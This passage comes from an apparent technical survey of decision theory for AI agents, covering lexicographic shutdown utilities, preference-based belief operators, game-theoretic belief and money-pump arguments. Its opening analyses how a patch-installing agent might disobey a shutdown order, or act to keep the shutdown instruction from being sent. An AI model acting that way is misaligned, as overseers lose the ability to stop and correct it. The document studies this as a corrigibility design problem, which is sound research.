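| Told to shut down: stays on and installs 11 patches | 110 | 110 | (0, 110) |
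| Told to stay on: installs 5 patches | 150 | ∞ | (1, 50) |
| Told to stay on: installs 11 patches | 210 | ∞ | (1, 110) |

With the finite bonus, the agent disobeys the instruction to shut down. A larger bonus only raises the number of patches needed to make disobeying worthwhile, so no finite bonus ensures obedience for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus makes the agent obey, but then installing five patches and installing eleven both have infinite utility when it is told to stay on. The difference between them, ∞ − ∞, is undefined, so the agent cannot tell which is better. Benavoli and colleagues call the acts incomparable.

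The two-level utility avoids both problems. Its first entry is 1 if the agent obeys and 0 if it does not, and its second is the total utility of its tasks. The agent therefore prefers obeying to disobeying however many patches are waiting, and between two equally obedient acts it prefers the one with the higher task utility. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when one fixed finite bonus is large enough, the two-level utility gives the same ranking as that bonus.

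However, the model assumes that the agent cannot affect whether the shutdown instruction is sent. If the agent could prevent the instruction, it could install eleven patches and score (1, 110), whereas letting the instruction arrive and obeying it would score (1, 0). The agent would therefore have a reason to interfere, even though it obeys every instruction it receives. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they do not discuss choices over time, in which an agent might give something up now to be able to manipulate the shutdown button later.

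### When every act carries some risk

Strict priority can also make the lower goals irrelevant. In the model, every act either obeys the instruction or does not, so ties are common. A real agent would usually face probabilities. Suppose it uses the expected value of each entry, which makes the first entry the probability of obeying. If installing a patch has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the shutdown mechanism and holding off has none, the agent will hold off, however useful the patch is. If holding off is risky too, the agent will choose whichever act has the smaller risk, and the patch's usefulness will matter only if the risks are exactly equal.

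Benavoli and colleagues raise a version of this objection. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot whose top-level rule is "do not kill" might refuse to drive out for a coffee. They reply that a shutdown instruction is easier to handle, because its meaning is fairly clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. For example, a qualified pilot can take over when an aircraft's autopilot shuts down. They think vaguer rules are much harder to put at the top level, but not impossible with similar safeguards.

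This is a good reason to choose shutdown rather than "do not kill" as the top-level goal, and it helps to make shutting down safe. But it doesn't show that different acts leave the agent with exactly the same chance of obeying. A software agent that changes the system it runs on could easily affect that chance.

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that any theory with strict priorities must deal with risk in one of three ways, each with a serious problem. If even the smallest risk to the higher goal is decisive, the theory forbids almost everything. If only certainty is decisive, the higher goal almost never matters, because almost nothing is certain. The theory could instead treat only risks above some threshold as decisive. But suppose the threshold is one in a million and each of two patches carries a risk of 0.6 in a million. The agent may install either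 patch, whether or not it installs the other, but it may not install both, because their combined risk exceeds the threshold. Courts face a similar difficulty. If they may convict whenever the chance of innocence is below some threshold, they will almost certainly punish some innocent people in the long run.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance. One possible repair is to apply the threshold to the agent's whole plan rather than to each act. The agent would then need to track the risks it had already taken and decide which future tasks justify using the rest of its risk allowance.

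Ranking the hypotheses does not remove the difficulty either. Suppose the agent treats a broken shutdown mechanism as infinitely less likely than a working one. Installing the patch and holding off then tie on obedience under p₁, so the agent must next compare the two options on either obedience under p₂ or its work under p₁. If it compares them on obedience, the remote risk again determines its choice. If it compares them on its work, it will accept that risk for any gain, however small.

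A finite bonus for obedience would let the agent weigh small risks, provided the designer also capped the total utility of its tasks. With a bonus of 100,000 and a cap of 1,000, the agent would always obey when it knew which acts were obedient. A one-in-a-billion risk of disobeying would reduce its expected utility by only 0.0001, so it could still install useful patches. But it would accept a risk of nearly 1 per cent if all 1,000 units were at stake. Strict priority rules out that trade, but it also rules out many harmless ones.

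### Priority with gaps

Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent can have both strict priorities and incomplete preferences. In the shutdown case, it could put obedience first and then rank its tasks by the unanimity rule, leaving some unranked.

Using the lower goal to fill gaps in the higher goal's ranking, as well as to break ties, can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose the higher goal ranks A+ above A but ranks neither against B, and the lower goal gives A a score of 3, B a score of 2 and A+ a score of 1. If the lower goal decided whenever the higher goal left two acts unranked, the agent would prefer A+ to A, A to B and B to A+. The agent can avoid such cycles by holding a set of complete lexicographic rankings and preferring one act to another only when all of them rank it higher.

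In *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, Siniscalchi (2026) allows some remote hypotheses to be unranked relative to each other. The example is a car maker in the early 2000s that is virtually certain that neither battery cars nor fuel-cell cars are viable. If research costs anything, the firm refuses to invest, whatever the possible profit. If a subsidy covers the whole cost, the firm prefers researching either technology to doing nothing, but it may have no ranking between the two.

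Siniscalchi represents such preferences with sequences of ordinary probability functions that fit the firm's conditional beliefs and in which the chance that either technology is viable shrinks to zero. The firm prefers one plan to another only if that plan eventually has the higher expected payoff in every such sequence. In some sequences the chance that batteries are viable shrinks much faster than the chance that fuel cells are, and in others the reverse is true, so even doubling the profit from batteries may not settle the choice. More definite beliefs can settle it. Suppose the firm thinks that if batteries are viable, fuel cells have an even chance of being viable too, and that if fuel cells are viable, batteries certainly are. Batteries are then twice as likely to be viable as fuel cells, and the firm prefers them if the profits are equal.

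Siniscalchi proves that these preferences depart from expected utility no more than is needed to give the agent beliefs after every event it might observe. The patch agent could take the same approach if it had no view on whether delayed or altered logs were more likely. It would then leave x and y unranked but still reject z.

Imprecise-probability theorists combine priority and gaps using *choice functions*, which specify the acts an agent does not reject from each set of alternatives. Seidenfeld and colleagues included an Archimedean axiom and represented such choices by applying E-admissibility to a set of probability-utility pairs. Without that axiom, lexicographic probability systems are the natural replacement. If the patch agent considers every p₂ that gives delayed logs a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, it may choose x or y, since each wins the tie-break under some of these distributions,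 but it cannot choose z, which loses under p₁.

Van Camp, Miranda and de Cooman ask in *Lexicographic choice functions without archimedeanicity* when choices have this form. One necessary condition is a convexity axiom, which requires that a permissible act remain permissible when mixtures of the available acts are added. Maximality can violate this axiom, as in the original patch example, where the trial was permissible until the agent could toss a coin between applying the patch and asking. Van Camp and colleagues show that an agent whose choices follow from pairwise comparisons alone satisfies the axiom exactly when a single lexicographic probability system gives those comparisons.

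Convexity alone does not guarantee that a choice function comes from a set of lexicographic systems. Van Camp and colleagues construct a counterexample with two states that satisfies all their axioms. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) reports that adding one more axiom guarantees such a representation when there are only two states. *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019) shows that every choice model with a property it calls mixing can be represented by a set of lexicographic systems.

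## When an event counts as settled

In ordinary comparisons, an agent that gives the possibility that its logs are accurate strict priority over the possibility that they are faulty acts as though they are accurate. But it still uses the second possibility to break ties, and it knows what it would do if it discovered a fault. Whether it believes its logs are accurate depends on how belief is defined. Economists usually say that an agent believes an event if it gives the event a probability of 1. This works well for an agent with one probability distribution, but an agent with incomplete preferences may have many, and an agent with strict priorities has an ordered list of them. For these agents, the definition needs to specify which distributions must give the event a probability of 1.

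### Reading beliefs from preferences

In 1997 Stephen Morris proposed defining belief from an agent's preferences, without using probabilities. Under one of his definitions, *Savage-belief*, an agent believes an event if the event's complement is Savage-null, meaning that what would happen if the event were false doesn't affect the agent's preferences. We could test for this belief by offering the agent a prize that it receives only if the event is false. An agent that believes the event will give up nothing for the prize, and won't even use it to choose between acts that are otherwise tied.

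The test also works for incomplete preferences. Suppose the patch agent follows the unanimity rule, with probabilities of compatibility from 0.4 to 0.8. Adding a prize for either compatibility or incompatibility improves an act at every one of those probabilities, so the agent believes neither that the patch is compatible nor that it is incompatible. An agent of this kind Savage-believes an event only if every probability function in its set gives the event a probability of 1, whereas some other accounts of belief set a lower threshold.

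Savage-belief is too demanding to describe the agent with the logs. To break the tie between acts x and y, that agent considers what would happen if the logs were faulty, so it does not Savage-believe that they are accurate. Yet it would not accept 0.01 less if the logs are accurate in return for a prize, however large, that is paid only if they are faulty. *The semantics of preference-based belief operators* (Asheim and Søvik, 2003) defines several kinds of belief that capture this difference. A later version appeared in 2005 as *Preference-based belief operators*. A *belief operator* maps an event to the states in which the agent believes it.

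### An order of priority among states

Asheim and Søvik assume a finite set of states and acts whose outcomes can be lotteries. The agent's preferences must be transitive and satisfy independence, and it must not be indifferent to everything. Its preferences can have gaps, but not within a single state. If the agent knew that the logs were delayed, for example, it would have to rank any two outcomes, and no outcome could matter infinitely more than another. It must also rank outcomes the same way in every state that is not Savage-null. The theory therefore applies to agents whose gaps come from uncertainty about the world, but not to someone who would still be torn between two careers after learning how each would turn out.

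One state is infinitely more likely than another if nothing at stake in the less likely state can reverse a preference that rests on the more likely one. Asheim and Søvik's remaining condition, *partitional priority*, requires that if s is infinitely more likely than t, then for any other state r, either s is infinitely more likely than r or r is infinitely more likely than t. They prove that complete preferences satisfying their other conditions always satisfy this one.

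Incomplete preferences may violate partitional priority. Suppose an agent prefers one act to another only when two advisers agree. Both advisers think accurate logs are infinitely more likely than altered ones. One thinks delayed logs are an everyday possibility, like accurate ones, and the other thinks they are as remote as altered ones. The agent can then rank delayed logs neither below accurate ones nor above altered ones, but partitional priority requires at least one of these rankings. Advisers could easily disagree in this way, so the condition is a real restriction on incomplete preferences.

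Given these conditions, Asheim and Søvik look for sets of states that take priority over everything outside them. A set A passes their test if the agent prefers one act to another whenever the first is at least as good in every state in A and better in at least one, whatever happens outside A. They prove that this is so exactly when every state in A is infinitely more likely than every state outside it. Two such sets cannot each contain a state that the other lacks, because each of those states would have to be infinitely more likely than the other. The sets therefore fit inside one another:

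ρ₁ ⊂ ρ₂ ⊂ … ⊂ ρ_L.

The smallest set, ρ₁, contains the states with the highest priority. The largest, ρ_L, contains every state the agent considers possible, which here means every state that is not Savage-null.

In the log example, p₁ assigns probability 1 to state a (accurate logs). Suppose again that p₂ assigns a probability q anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 to state b (delayed logs) and the remaining probability to state c (altered logs). Acts x and y tie in state a, and y is better in b but worse in c. The agent does not rank x and y, because y's advantage under p₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.4.

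The agent still has a clear order of priority. The sets {a} and {a, b, c} pass the test. The set {a, b} fails because y is as good as x in state a and better in state b, but the agent does not prefer y. The nested sets are therefore ρ₁ = {a} and ρ₂ = {a, b, c}. Any other range for q strictly between 0 and 1 would give the same two sets, so the agent's beliefs can be definite even when its probabilities are not.

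### Certain, robust and plain belief

Asheim and Søvik use the nested sets to define beliefs of different strengths:

- The agent has a *certain belief* in A if A contains every state in ρ_L. This is Morris's Savage-belief.
- It has a *conditional belief* in A, given some information φ, if A contains all the highest-priority states that φ leaves open. To find these, take the smallest nested set that has any state in common with φ, and keep the states they share.
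- It has a *plain belief* in A if it believes A before it gets any information. A must then contain every state in ρ₁.
- It has a *robust belief* in A if it believes A given any information that leaves A possible. Asheim and Søvik call this "full belief", and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker called it "absolutely robust belief".

Asheim and Søvik prove that the agent robustly believes A exactly when the possible states in A make up one of the nested sets. This is easier to check than testing the belief against every possible piece of information.

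It follows that certain belief implies robust belief, which implies plain belief. If A contains every possible state, then the possible states in A make up ρ_L, which is one of the nested sets. If the possible states in A make up any nested set, A contains ρ₁, because ρ₁ lies inside all the others. The log agent shows that neither implication works in reverse:

| Event | Plain belief | Robust belief | Certain belief |
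|---|---|---|---|
| {a}: the logs are accurate | Yes | Yes | No |
| {a, b}: the logs are not altered | Yes | No | No |
| {a, c}: the logs are not delayed | Yes | No | No |
| {b, c}: the logs are faulty | No | No | No |
| {a, b, c}: one of the three is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The smallest nested set that shares a state with {b, c} is {a, b, c}. So if the agent learns that the logs are faulty, it believes that they are either delayed or altered, and has no belief about which.

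Plain, conditional and certain belief all have the properties logicians usually want. The agent believes each of two events if and only if it believes that both hold, and it never believes a contradiction. It is also certain about what it does and does not believe. But any of these beliefs can be false, since the agent may consider the actual state impossible.

If new information is compatible with what the agent plainly believes, the agent keeps its beliefs and adds the information to them. If the information contradicts those beliefs, the agent moves to the next nested set that is compatible with the information. An agent that satisfies the Archimedean axiom has only one nested set, so it has no other set to move to, and plain, robust and certain belief are the same for it. Asheim and Søvik conclude that a useful theory of changing one's mind has to give up that axiom.

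### Why a weaker claim can be less secure

In the table, the agent robustly believes that the logs are accurate but does not robustly believe that they are unaltered, even though accurate logs are unaltered by definition.

An agent can robustly believe {a} without robustly believing the weaker claim {a, b}. A robust belief has to survive only information that leaves it possible, and a weaker claim is compatible with more information. Learning that the logs are faulty makes {a} impossible, so it does not count against the agent's robust belief in {a}. But {a, b} remains possible, because the logs may be delayed. The agent then has to consider altered logs as well as delayed ones and no longer believes {a, b}.

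This does not make the agent inconsistent, since it still plainly believes that the logs are unaltered. But a program that kept a list of its robust beliefs could not add everything that follows from them. It could safely combine two of them into one, because the possible states where one belief holds all lie within the set where the other holds, so the states where both hold are just the smaller set.

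The agent could also gain a robust belief by forming a firmer view about remote possibilities. If it thought delayed logs were infinitely more likely than altered ones, its nested sets would be {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. It would then robustly believe that the logs were unaltered, and would keep this belief after learning that they were faulty.

### Two beliefs that do not combine

Morris also defined a weaker notion of belief, which he called *strong belief*. An agent strongly believes an event if it prefers one act to another whenever the first is better in every state in the event. *Deriving Belief Operators from Preferences* (Asheim, 2000) compares this with plain belief. Plain belief always implies Morris's strong belief, because an act that is better throughout the event is also better throughout ρ₁. If preferences are complete, the two are equivalent, and both mean that p₁ gives the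 event a probability of 1. They can differ when preferences are incomplete.

Suppose a different agent prefers one act to another if the first is better both when the logs are accurate and when they are delayed. It also prefers the first act if that act is better both when the logs are accurate and when they are altered, or if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Its only other preferences are those that follow by transitivity. In Morris's sense, this agent strongly believes that the logs are not altered and strongly believes that they are not delayed. One would expect it to combine these beliefs and conclude that the logs are accurate.

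To strongly believe that the logs are accurate, the agent would have to prefer (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1), where the numbers are the utilities for accurate, delayed and altered logs. If utilities can be any number, it does, by transitivity. It prefers (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, −1, 2), which is worse when the logs are accurate and when they are delayed. It also prefers (0.5, −1, 2) to (0, 1, 1), which is worse when the logs are accurate and when they are altered.

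But if all utilities must lie between 0 and 1, the act in the middle does not exist, and no other act can replace it. The agent then strongly believes both claims without strongly believing their combination. Asheim proves that an upper or lower limit alone is enough to cause this failure.

Plain belief avoids the problem because it is harder to attain. The only set that passes the priority test for this agent is {a, b, c}, so the agent plainly believes neither of the two claims and has no beliefs to combine. Asheim thinks the bounded case deserves particular attention because any game with a finite number of outcomes has a highest and a lowest utility. The patch agent's utilities are also bounded, from −10 to 10. Plain belief therefore seems the safer definition for an agent that needs to draw conclusions from several beliefs together.

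### Assumption and cautious belief

Game theorists developed similar operators to explain how a player can be confident that an opponent is rational without completely ruling out irrational actions. Brandenburger and Keisler set out one such operator, *assumption*, in a 2002 paper and developed the theory with Friedenberg in a 2008 article. When there are finitely many states and the agent considers them all possible, the agent assumes an event if, whenever it strictly prefers one act to another given the event, it also strictly prefers that act overall.

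Asheim and Søvik prove that assumption is the same as robust belief if preferences are complete and come from a lexicographic probability system whose distributions do not overlap. If they overlap, an agent can robustly believe an event without assuming it. Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, discuss a game from Brandenburger and colleagues in which this matters. Ann's payoffs are:

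| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Centre | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Top | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ann plays Middle | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ann plays Bottom | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Bob gets 0 from Left and 1 from Centre or Right, so if he is rational he never plays Left. Suppose Ann's p₁ gives Centre and Right a probability of ½ each. All three of her actions are then worth 2. Suppose her p₂ gives Left a probability of 0.4, Centre 0.1 and Right 0.5. Under p₂, Top and Middle are worth 2 and Bottom is worth 2.4, so she plays Bottom.

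Ann robustly believes that Bob is rational, because Centre and Right both have positive probability before Left does. But she does not assume it, because including Left changes her preference between Middle and Top. Given that Bob plays Centre or Right, she prefers Middle, since the two tie under p₁ and p₂ puts more weight on Right. When she includes Left, they also tie under p₂, so she no longer prefers Middle.

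Dekel and colleagues found the general condition for assumption when distributions overlap. The agent assumes an event if the earlier distributions each give it probability 1, together they cover every state in it, and each later distribution, restricted to the event, is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The last requirement means that later distributions add nothing new about states inside the event. Ann's p₂ fails it because p₂ makes Right five times as likely as Centre, whereas p₁ makes them equally likely.

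Bottom can be the best action only if Ann's first distribution to include Left favours Right, and all her earlier ones treat Centre and Right as equally likely. So if the states are just Bob's three actions, Ann cannot consider all of them possible, assume that Bob is rational, and still play Bottom. This is awkward because no other action or mixture of actions dominates Bottom, even after we eliminate Left. (Game theorists call Wald's kind of dominance *weak* dominance.) To restore the match between assumption and elimination, analysts need to describe Bob's beliefs as well as his actions.

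Catonini and De Vito propose *cautious belief* instead. They use Lo's 1999 definition of "infinitely more likely", by which E is infinitely more likely than F if the agent would rather bet on E than on F whatever the two prizes are. For a lexicographic agent, this means E gets positive probability at an earlier level than F. An agent has a *weak belief* in E if E is infinitely more likely than its complement, or equivalently if p₁ gives E probability 1. The agent cautiously believes E if each part of E that affects payoffs is infinitely more likely than the complement of E. Ann cautiously believes that Bob is rational, since Centre and Right each come before Left.

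Lo's definition also fixes a fault in Blume and colleagues' definition. In their coin example, their definition makes heads and tails each infinitely more likely than the edge, but "heads or tails" is not. Under Lo's definition, "heads or tails" is also infinitely more likely than the edge, because anyone who would rather bet on heads than on the edge would also rather bet on "heads or tails" than on the edge.

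When an agent considers every state possible and every state affects payoffs, cautious belief and robust belief are the same. They differ in games, where a complete description of the opponent includes his beliefs as well as his action. Assumption requires the agent to take account of every part of the event, including differences in the opponent's beliefs, while cautious belief requires this only for his actions.

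This difference helps explain a well-known problem with assumption. Suppose Ann assumes that Bob is rational, assumes that he assumes that she is, and so on. Brandenburger and colleagues showed that any finite number of these rounds justifies one more round of eliminating weakly dominated actions. They also showed that no player can satisfy all the rounds at once in a continuous model that includes every possible belief. Each round can exclude further beliefs that Bob might hold, even after it has stopped excluding actions, so no finite list of distributions can satisfy every round. Cautious belief avoids this problem because Bob has only finitely many actions. Catonini and De Vito prove that common cautious belief in cautious rationality is possible in a sufficiently rich model, and that it leads to exactly the actions that survive repeated elimination.

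### Predicting another player

The difference between plain and robust belief can change what players do. Suppose Ann and Bob each have to choose a data format, F or G, for a joint project, and Ann can also stay out. The payoffs are those of another example in Catonini and De Vito, with Ann's first:

| | Bob uses F | Bob uses G |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann uses F | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
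| Ann uses G | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Using G is irrational for Ann, because it gives her at most 1 and she can get 2 by staying out. Suppose Bob's first distribution assigns probability 1 to Ann staying out, and that if she joined, he would put the probability of her using F between 0.4 and 0.7. His beliefs have the same structure as the log agent's, with staying out in place of accurate logs, F in place of delayed logs and G in place of altered logs. He plainly believes, but does not robustly believe, that Ann is rational, which here means that she will either stay out or use F.

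If Ann joins and Bob's probability for F is q, using F is worth q to him and using G is worth 3(1 − q). Even at q = 0.7, G is worth more (0.9 versus 0.7), so he uses G. If Ann foresees this, she stays out, and nothing happens that would make Bob reconsider.

If Bob instead robustly believed that Ann was rational, then on seeing her join he would conclude that she was going to use F, since only F could give her more than the 2 she had turned down. He would then use F too. If Ann expected this, she would join and get 3.

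Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi defined another kind of *strong belief*, unrelated to Morris's, for games in which players move in sequence. A player strongly believes an event if he gives it probability 1 at the start and at every later point in the game that is compatible with it. Asheim and Søvik show that robust belief implies this kind of strong belief, which implies plain belief. This strong belief is weaker than robust belief because it has to hold only under evidence that the game can provide. If Bob sees whether Ann has joined before he chooses, strong belief in her rationality is enough to make him use F.

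Strong belief is not enough if Bob has to choose without knowing Ann's choice. If he is sure that Ann will stay out, he expects 2 from either format, and strong belief does not tell him how to break the tie. Cautious belief does, because it makes him consider Ann more likely to use F than G. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) combines the two ideas in *c-strong belief*, which is cautious belief at the start and at every later point compatible with the event. De Vito represents beliefs by probabilities that can be infinitesimal. A player then c-strongly believes an event if, at each of these points, the probability of its complement is infinitely smaller than that of every strategy in the event that is still possible.

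De Vito's procedure first keeps the strategies that are best for some player who rules nothing out. It then keeps those that are best for a player who also c-strongly believes that the others choose such strategies, and so on. These players follow what Battigalli called the *best rationalization principle*. Even when an opponent surprises them, they attribute to the opponent the most sophisticated reasoning that fits the moves so far. De Vito proves that the procedure gives the same result as repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies. In the format game, this eliminates Ann's use of G, then Bob's use of G, and then Ann's option of staying out, so both use F.

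This prediction depends on which beliefs Bob thinks Ann could have. If everyone takes for granted that Ann expects Bob to use G, joining is irrational for her whichever format she uses. If she joins anyway, Bob can't use his belief in her rationality to predict what she will do next. Catonini and De Vito show that, in a model that restricts beliefs this way, Ann staying out and Bob using G is consistent with common cautious belief. An agent that predicts another therefore needs both a robust belief that the other is rational and a good account of what the other might believe.

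| Kind of belief | What it demands | What evidence can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Nothing outside the event affects preferences | None that the agent considers possible |
| Robust | Every possible state in the event has priority over every state outside it | Only evidence that rules out the event |
| Assumption | Nothing outside the event cancels or reverses a strict preference given the event | Only evidence that rules out the event |
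| Cautious | Every part of the event that affects payoffs is infinitely more likely than the complement | Evidence that rules out the event, or evidence about things that do not affect payoffs, such as an opponent's thoughts |
| Strong (Battigalli and Siniscalchi) | Probability 1 at the start and at every later point compatible with the event | Within the game, only moves that rule out the event |
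| c-strong | Cautious belief at the start and at every later point compatible with the event | Within the game, only moves that rule out the event |
| Plain, or weak | The event contains all the highest-priority states | Evidence that rules out all of those states, even if the event is still possible |

### Belief with a credal set

A player can also combine confidence with caution by having a set of probabilities that are in no particular order. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin (2019), in *Strategic Cautiousness as an Expression of Robustness to Ambiguity*, say that an agent assumes an event if at least one probability function in its credal set gives positive probability to every state in the event and none to states outside it. (They state this more generally, for infinite sets of states.) They illustrate the problem it solves with this game:

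| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays T | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Ann plays D | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

For Bob, L is never worse than R and is better if Ann plays D, so a cautious and rational Bob plays L. If Ann has a single probability function, she cannot believe that Bob is cautious and rational while also being cautious about R herself.

A credal set lets her make both assumptions. Suppose her probability for L is anywhere from 0.75 to 1. The function that gives L a probability of 1 lets her assume that Bob is cautious and rational, and any of the others lets her assume that he might play either action. T is her best choice whenever the probability of L is above one half, so it is best at every probability in her set. She needs separate functions because one that covers only L does not cover the larger event. Each round of reasoning about Bob's beliefs can add another function, and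 the set can be any size. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin use this to show that players can satisfy every round of assumption at once, and that the resulting actions are again those that survive repeated elimination.

This kind of assumption is much weaker than belief in the usual sense. An agent whose probability for L ranged from 0 to 1 would assume both that Bob plays L and that he plays R, whereas Asheim and Søvik's agent could never robustly believe both. In Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin's theory, assuming an event is closer to treating it as a hypothesis that one's choice must take into account.

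Their theory gets its force from a demanding definition of rationality, under which an action must be best at every probability in the set. Maximality and E-admissibility are much weaker requirements. For the agent that is completely unsure about Bob, no action is best at every probability, so it has no rational choice in this sense. The patch agent has the same problem after three cases, because applying the patch is best at the top of its interval and asking is best at the bottom. The definition works well for explaining how players might reach a solution to a game, but an agent with real ambiguity often has no choice that satisfies it.

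### Belief without additive probabilities

Another way to represent ambiguity is a *capacity*, which gives each event a weight from 0 to 1. An event never has a smaller weight than an event inside it, but the weights of separate events need not add up as probabilities do. The agent values acts by their *Choquet expected utility*. It ranks an act's outcomes from best to worst and weights each one by how much the capacity rises when the states that yield it are added to those that yield something better. A bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise is worth the event's capacity.

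In *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Dominiak and Schipper (2019) apply Morris's test to such agents, so that an agent believes an event if the complement is Savage-null. If v is the capacity, this means that for every event F inside E,

v(F or not-E) = v(F).

In words, adding the complement of E to a bet never makes the bet more valuable.

An agent can assign an event a capacity of 1 without believing it. Suppose an agent assigns a capacity of 1 to its logs being unaltered and 0 to their being altered. It may still assign 0.3 to the logs being delayed and 0.6 to their being faulty, meaning either delayed or altered. A bet on altered logs alone is worth nothing to this agent, but extending a bet on delayed logs to cover altered ones doubles the bet's value. The possibility of altered logs therefore affects the agent's preferences, so it does not believe that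 the logs are unaltered.

Dominiak and Schipper prove that an agent believes an event exactly when the event has a capacity of 1 and is *unambiguous*. An event is unambiguous if the agent's preferences between acts that differ only inside it do not depend on what happens outside it, and the same holds for its complement. The event in the example is ambiguous, so a designer who checked only whether its capacity was 1 would conclude that the agent had settled a question that still affected its choices.

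Dominiak and Schipper use the definition to study players who believe that their opponents maximise Choquet expected utility, believe that their opponents believe the same of them, and so on. They find that common belief in ambiguity aversion enlarges the set of actions such players might take, while common belief in a liking for ambiguity shrinks it. A player predicting an ambiguity-averse opponent may therefore have to allow for more actions, even if it is sure the opponent is rational.

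## Whether unranked options cost an agent over several choices

If an agent cannot rank two acts and makes only one choice, picking either does it no harm by its own standards. Critics of incomplete preferences say the harm comes from a series of choices.

Suppose the patch agent has booked a human reviewer to ask about the patch. Someone offers to swap the booking for permission to apply the patch, and then offers to swap that permission for a new booking worth 0.5 less than the original whether or not the patch is compatible. The agent cannot rank applying the patch against the original booking. It cannot rank applying against the new booking either, because the expected value of applying minus that of the new booking is 13p − 7.5, which runs from −2.3 to 2.9 over the agent's interval for p. The unanimity rule therefore permits both swaps. If the agent makes both, it ends up with the worse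 booking when it could have kept the original.

This is a version of the *money pump* that Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. It works only if the agent judges each swap separately, since an agent that looked ahead could plan to stop at B. The agent must also ignore its past choices, because once it holds B, its only reason to refuse A− is that A− is worse than A, which is no longer on offer. Finally, the argument relies on the assumption that the agent might make any swap its preferences permit. Those preferences never require either swap, so the pump is *non-forcing*.

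### Gustafsson's forced payment

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, agrees that this pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the exploiter may have merely traded B for A. But he uses it to build a second pump that forces the agent to pay.

Gustafsson starts from the claim that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free, so if the agent makes both swaps, at least one must be irrational. The swap from B to A− is not, because A is no longer available and the agent does not prefer B to A−. Giving up A must therefore be irrational. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent later does. It follows that the agent should never give up A for a choice between A− and B unless it prefers B to A. We can call this rule *precaution*.

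Precaution protects the agent from the simple pump but not from the following series of four offers. The agent starts with the original booking and knows all the offers in advance. The series ends when the agent accepts an offer. If it refuses all four, it keeps the booking.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks, and pays 0.5 | Gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Asks, and pays 1 | Gets offer 3 |
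| 3 | Applies the patch | Gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Applies the patch, and pays 0.5 | Asks, and pays nothing |

The agent reasons backwards. At offer 4 it might accept or refuse, because it cannot rank applying the patch with a fee against asking. Precaution therefore requires it to accept offer 3, since refusing might leave it applying the patch with a fee. Offer 2 is now effectively a choice between asking with a fee of 1 and applying the patch, and again the agent might accept or refuse. Precaution therefore requires it to accept offer 1, and it pays 0.5 for a booking it already had.

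This argument relies on a premise like Hammond's, that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach. An agent that sticks to its plans unless it prefers to depart from them can plan to refuse all four offers. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to choose this way, but he sees no reason why it should. At offer 4, the agent's only objection to applying with a fee is that it could have applied without one. Gustafsson regards that missed chance as a sunk cost because the agent can no longer take it.

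### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the agent needs only a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. At offer 4, the agent has turned down applying without a fee, so it will not apply with one. It knows this from the start, so it can safely refuse every offer.

Thornley also shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The agent would turn down A to reach a choice between B and C only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If the policy then rules out B for being worse than A, C must be no worse than A. The agent cannot prefer B to C, because C would then be worse than B, and so worse than A too.

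If an agent has no preference between its remaining options, it can use its memory to choose one without ending up with something it likes less. This holds even if Gustafsson is right that the agent's past gives it no reason to prefer any of them. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while writers on AI safety usually want to know what advanced agents will do. A capable program could adopt the policy even if rationality didn't require it.

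These writers often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent risks choosing a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Gustafsson's book comes closer, with an argument for each axiom of expected utility theory, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the usual forms of independence assume completeness. Only his arguments against cyclic preferences and for a weak form of independence do not.

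Some defenders of incomplete preferences may have trouble preserving transitivity. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that transitivity fails in any plausible theory that combines incomplete preferences with the principle that an agent should not prefer one option to another that never does worse. It also argues that the money pump against intransitive preferences is more serious than the one against incomplete preferences. The principle permits leaving the dollar in Hare's two-box case. An agent that follows the unanimity rule takes the dollar, and its preferences remain transitive.

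### Refusing a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, makes a similar argument against credal sets. His example is a pair of bets on a claim whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.8, but he notes that a suitable pair exists for any interval. This pair works for the patch agent:

| Bet | Compatible | Incompatible | Expected utility | At p = 0.4 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
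| Against the patch | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | 5 | −5 |
| On the patch | 11 | −14 | 25p − 14 | −4 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone offers the agent the bet against the patch and then the bet on it. The agent knows that both offers are coming and learns nothing in between. Accepting both bets gains 1 whatever the value of p, while refusing both gains nothing. An agent with a single probability will never refuse both, because it accepts the bet against the patch if p is below 0.6 and the bet on the patch if p is above 0.56. But an agent with a credal set may refuse both if it applies maximality or E-admissibility to each bet separately.

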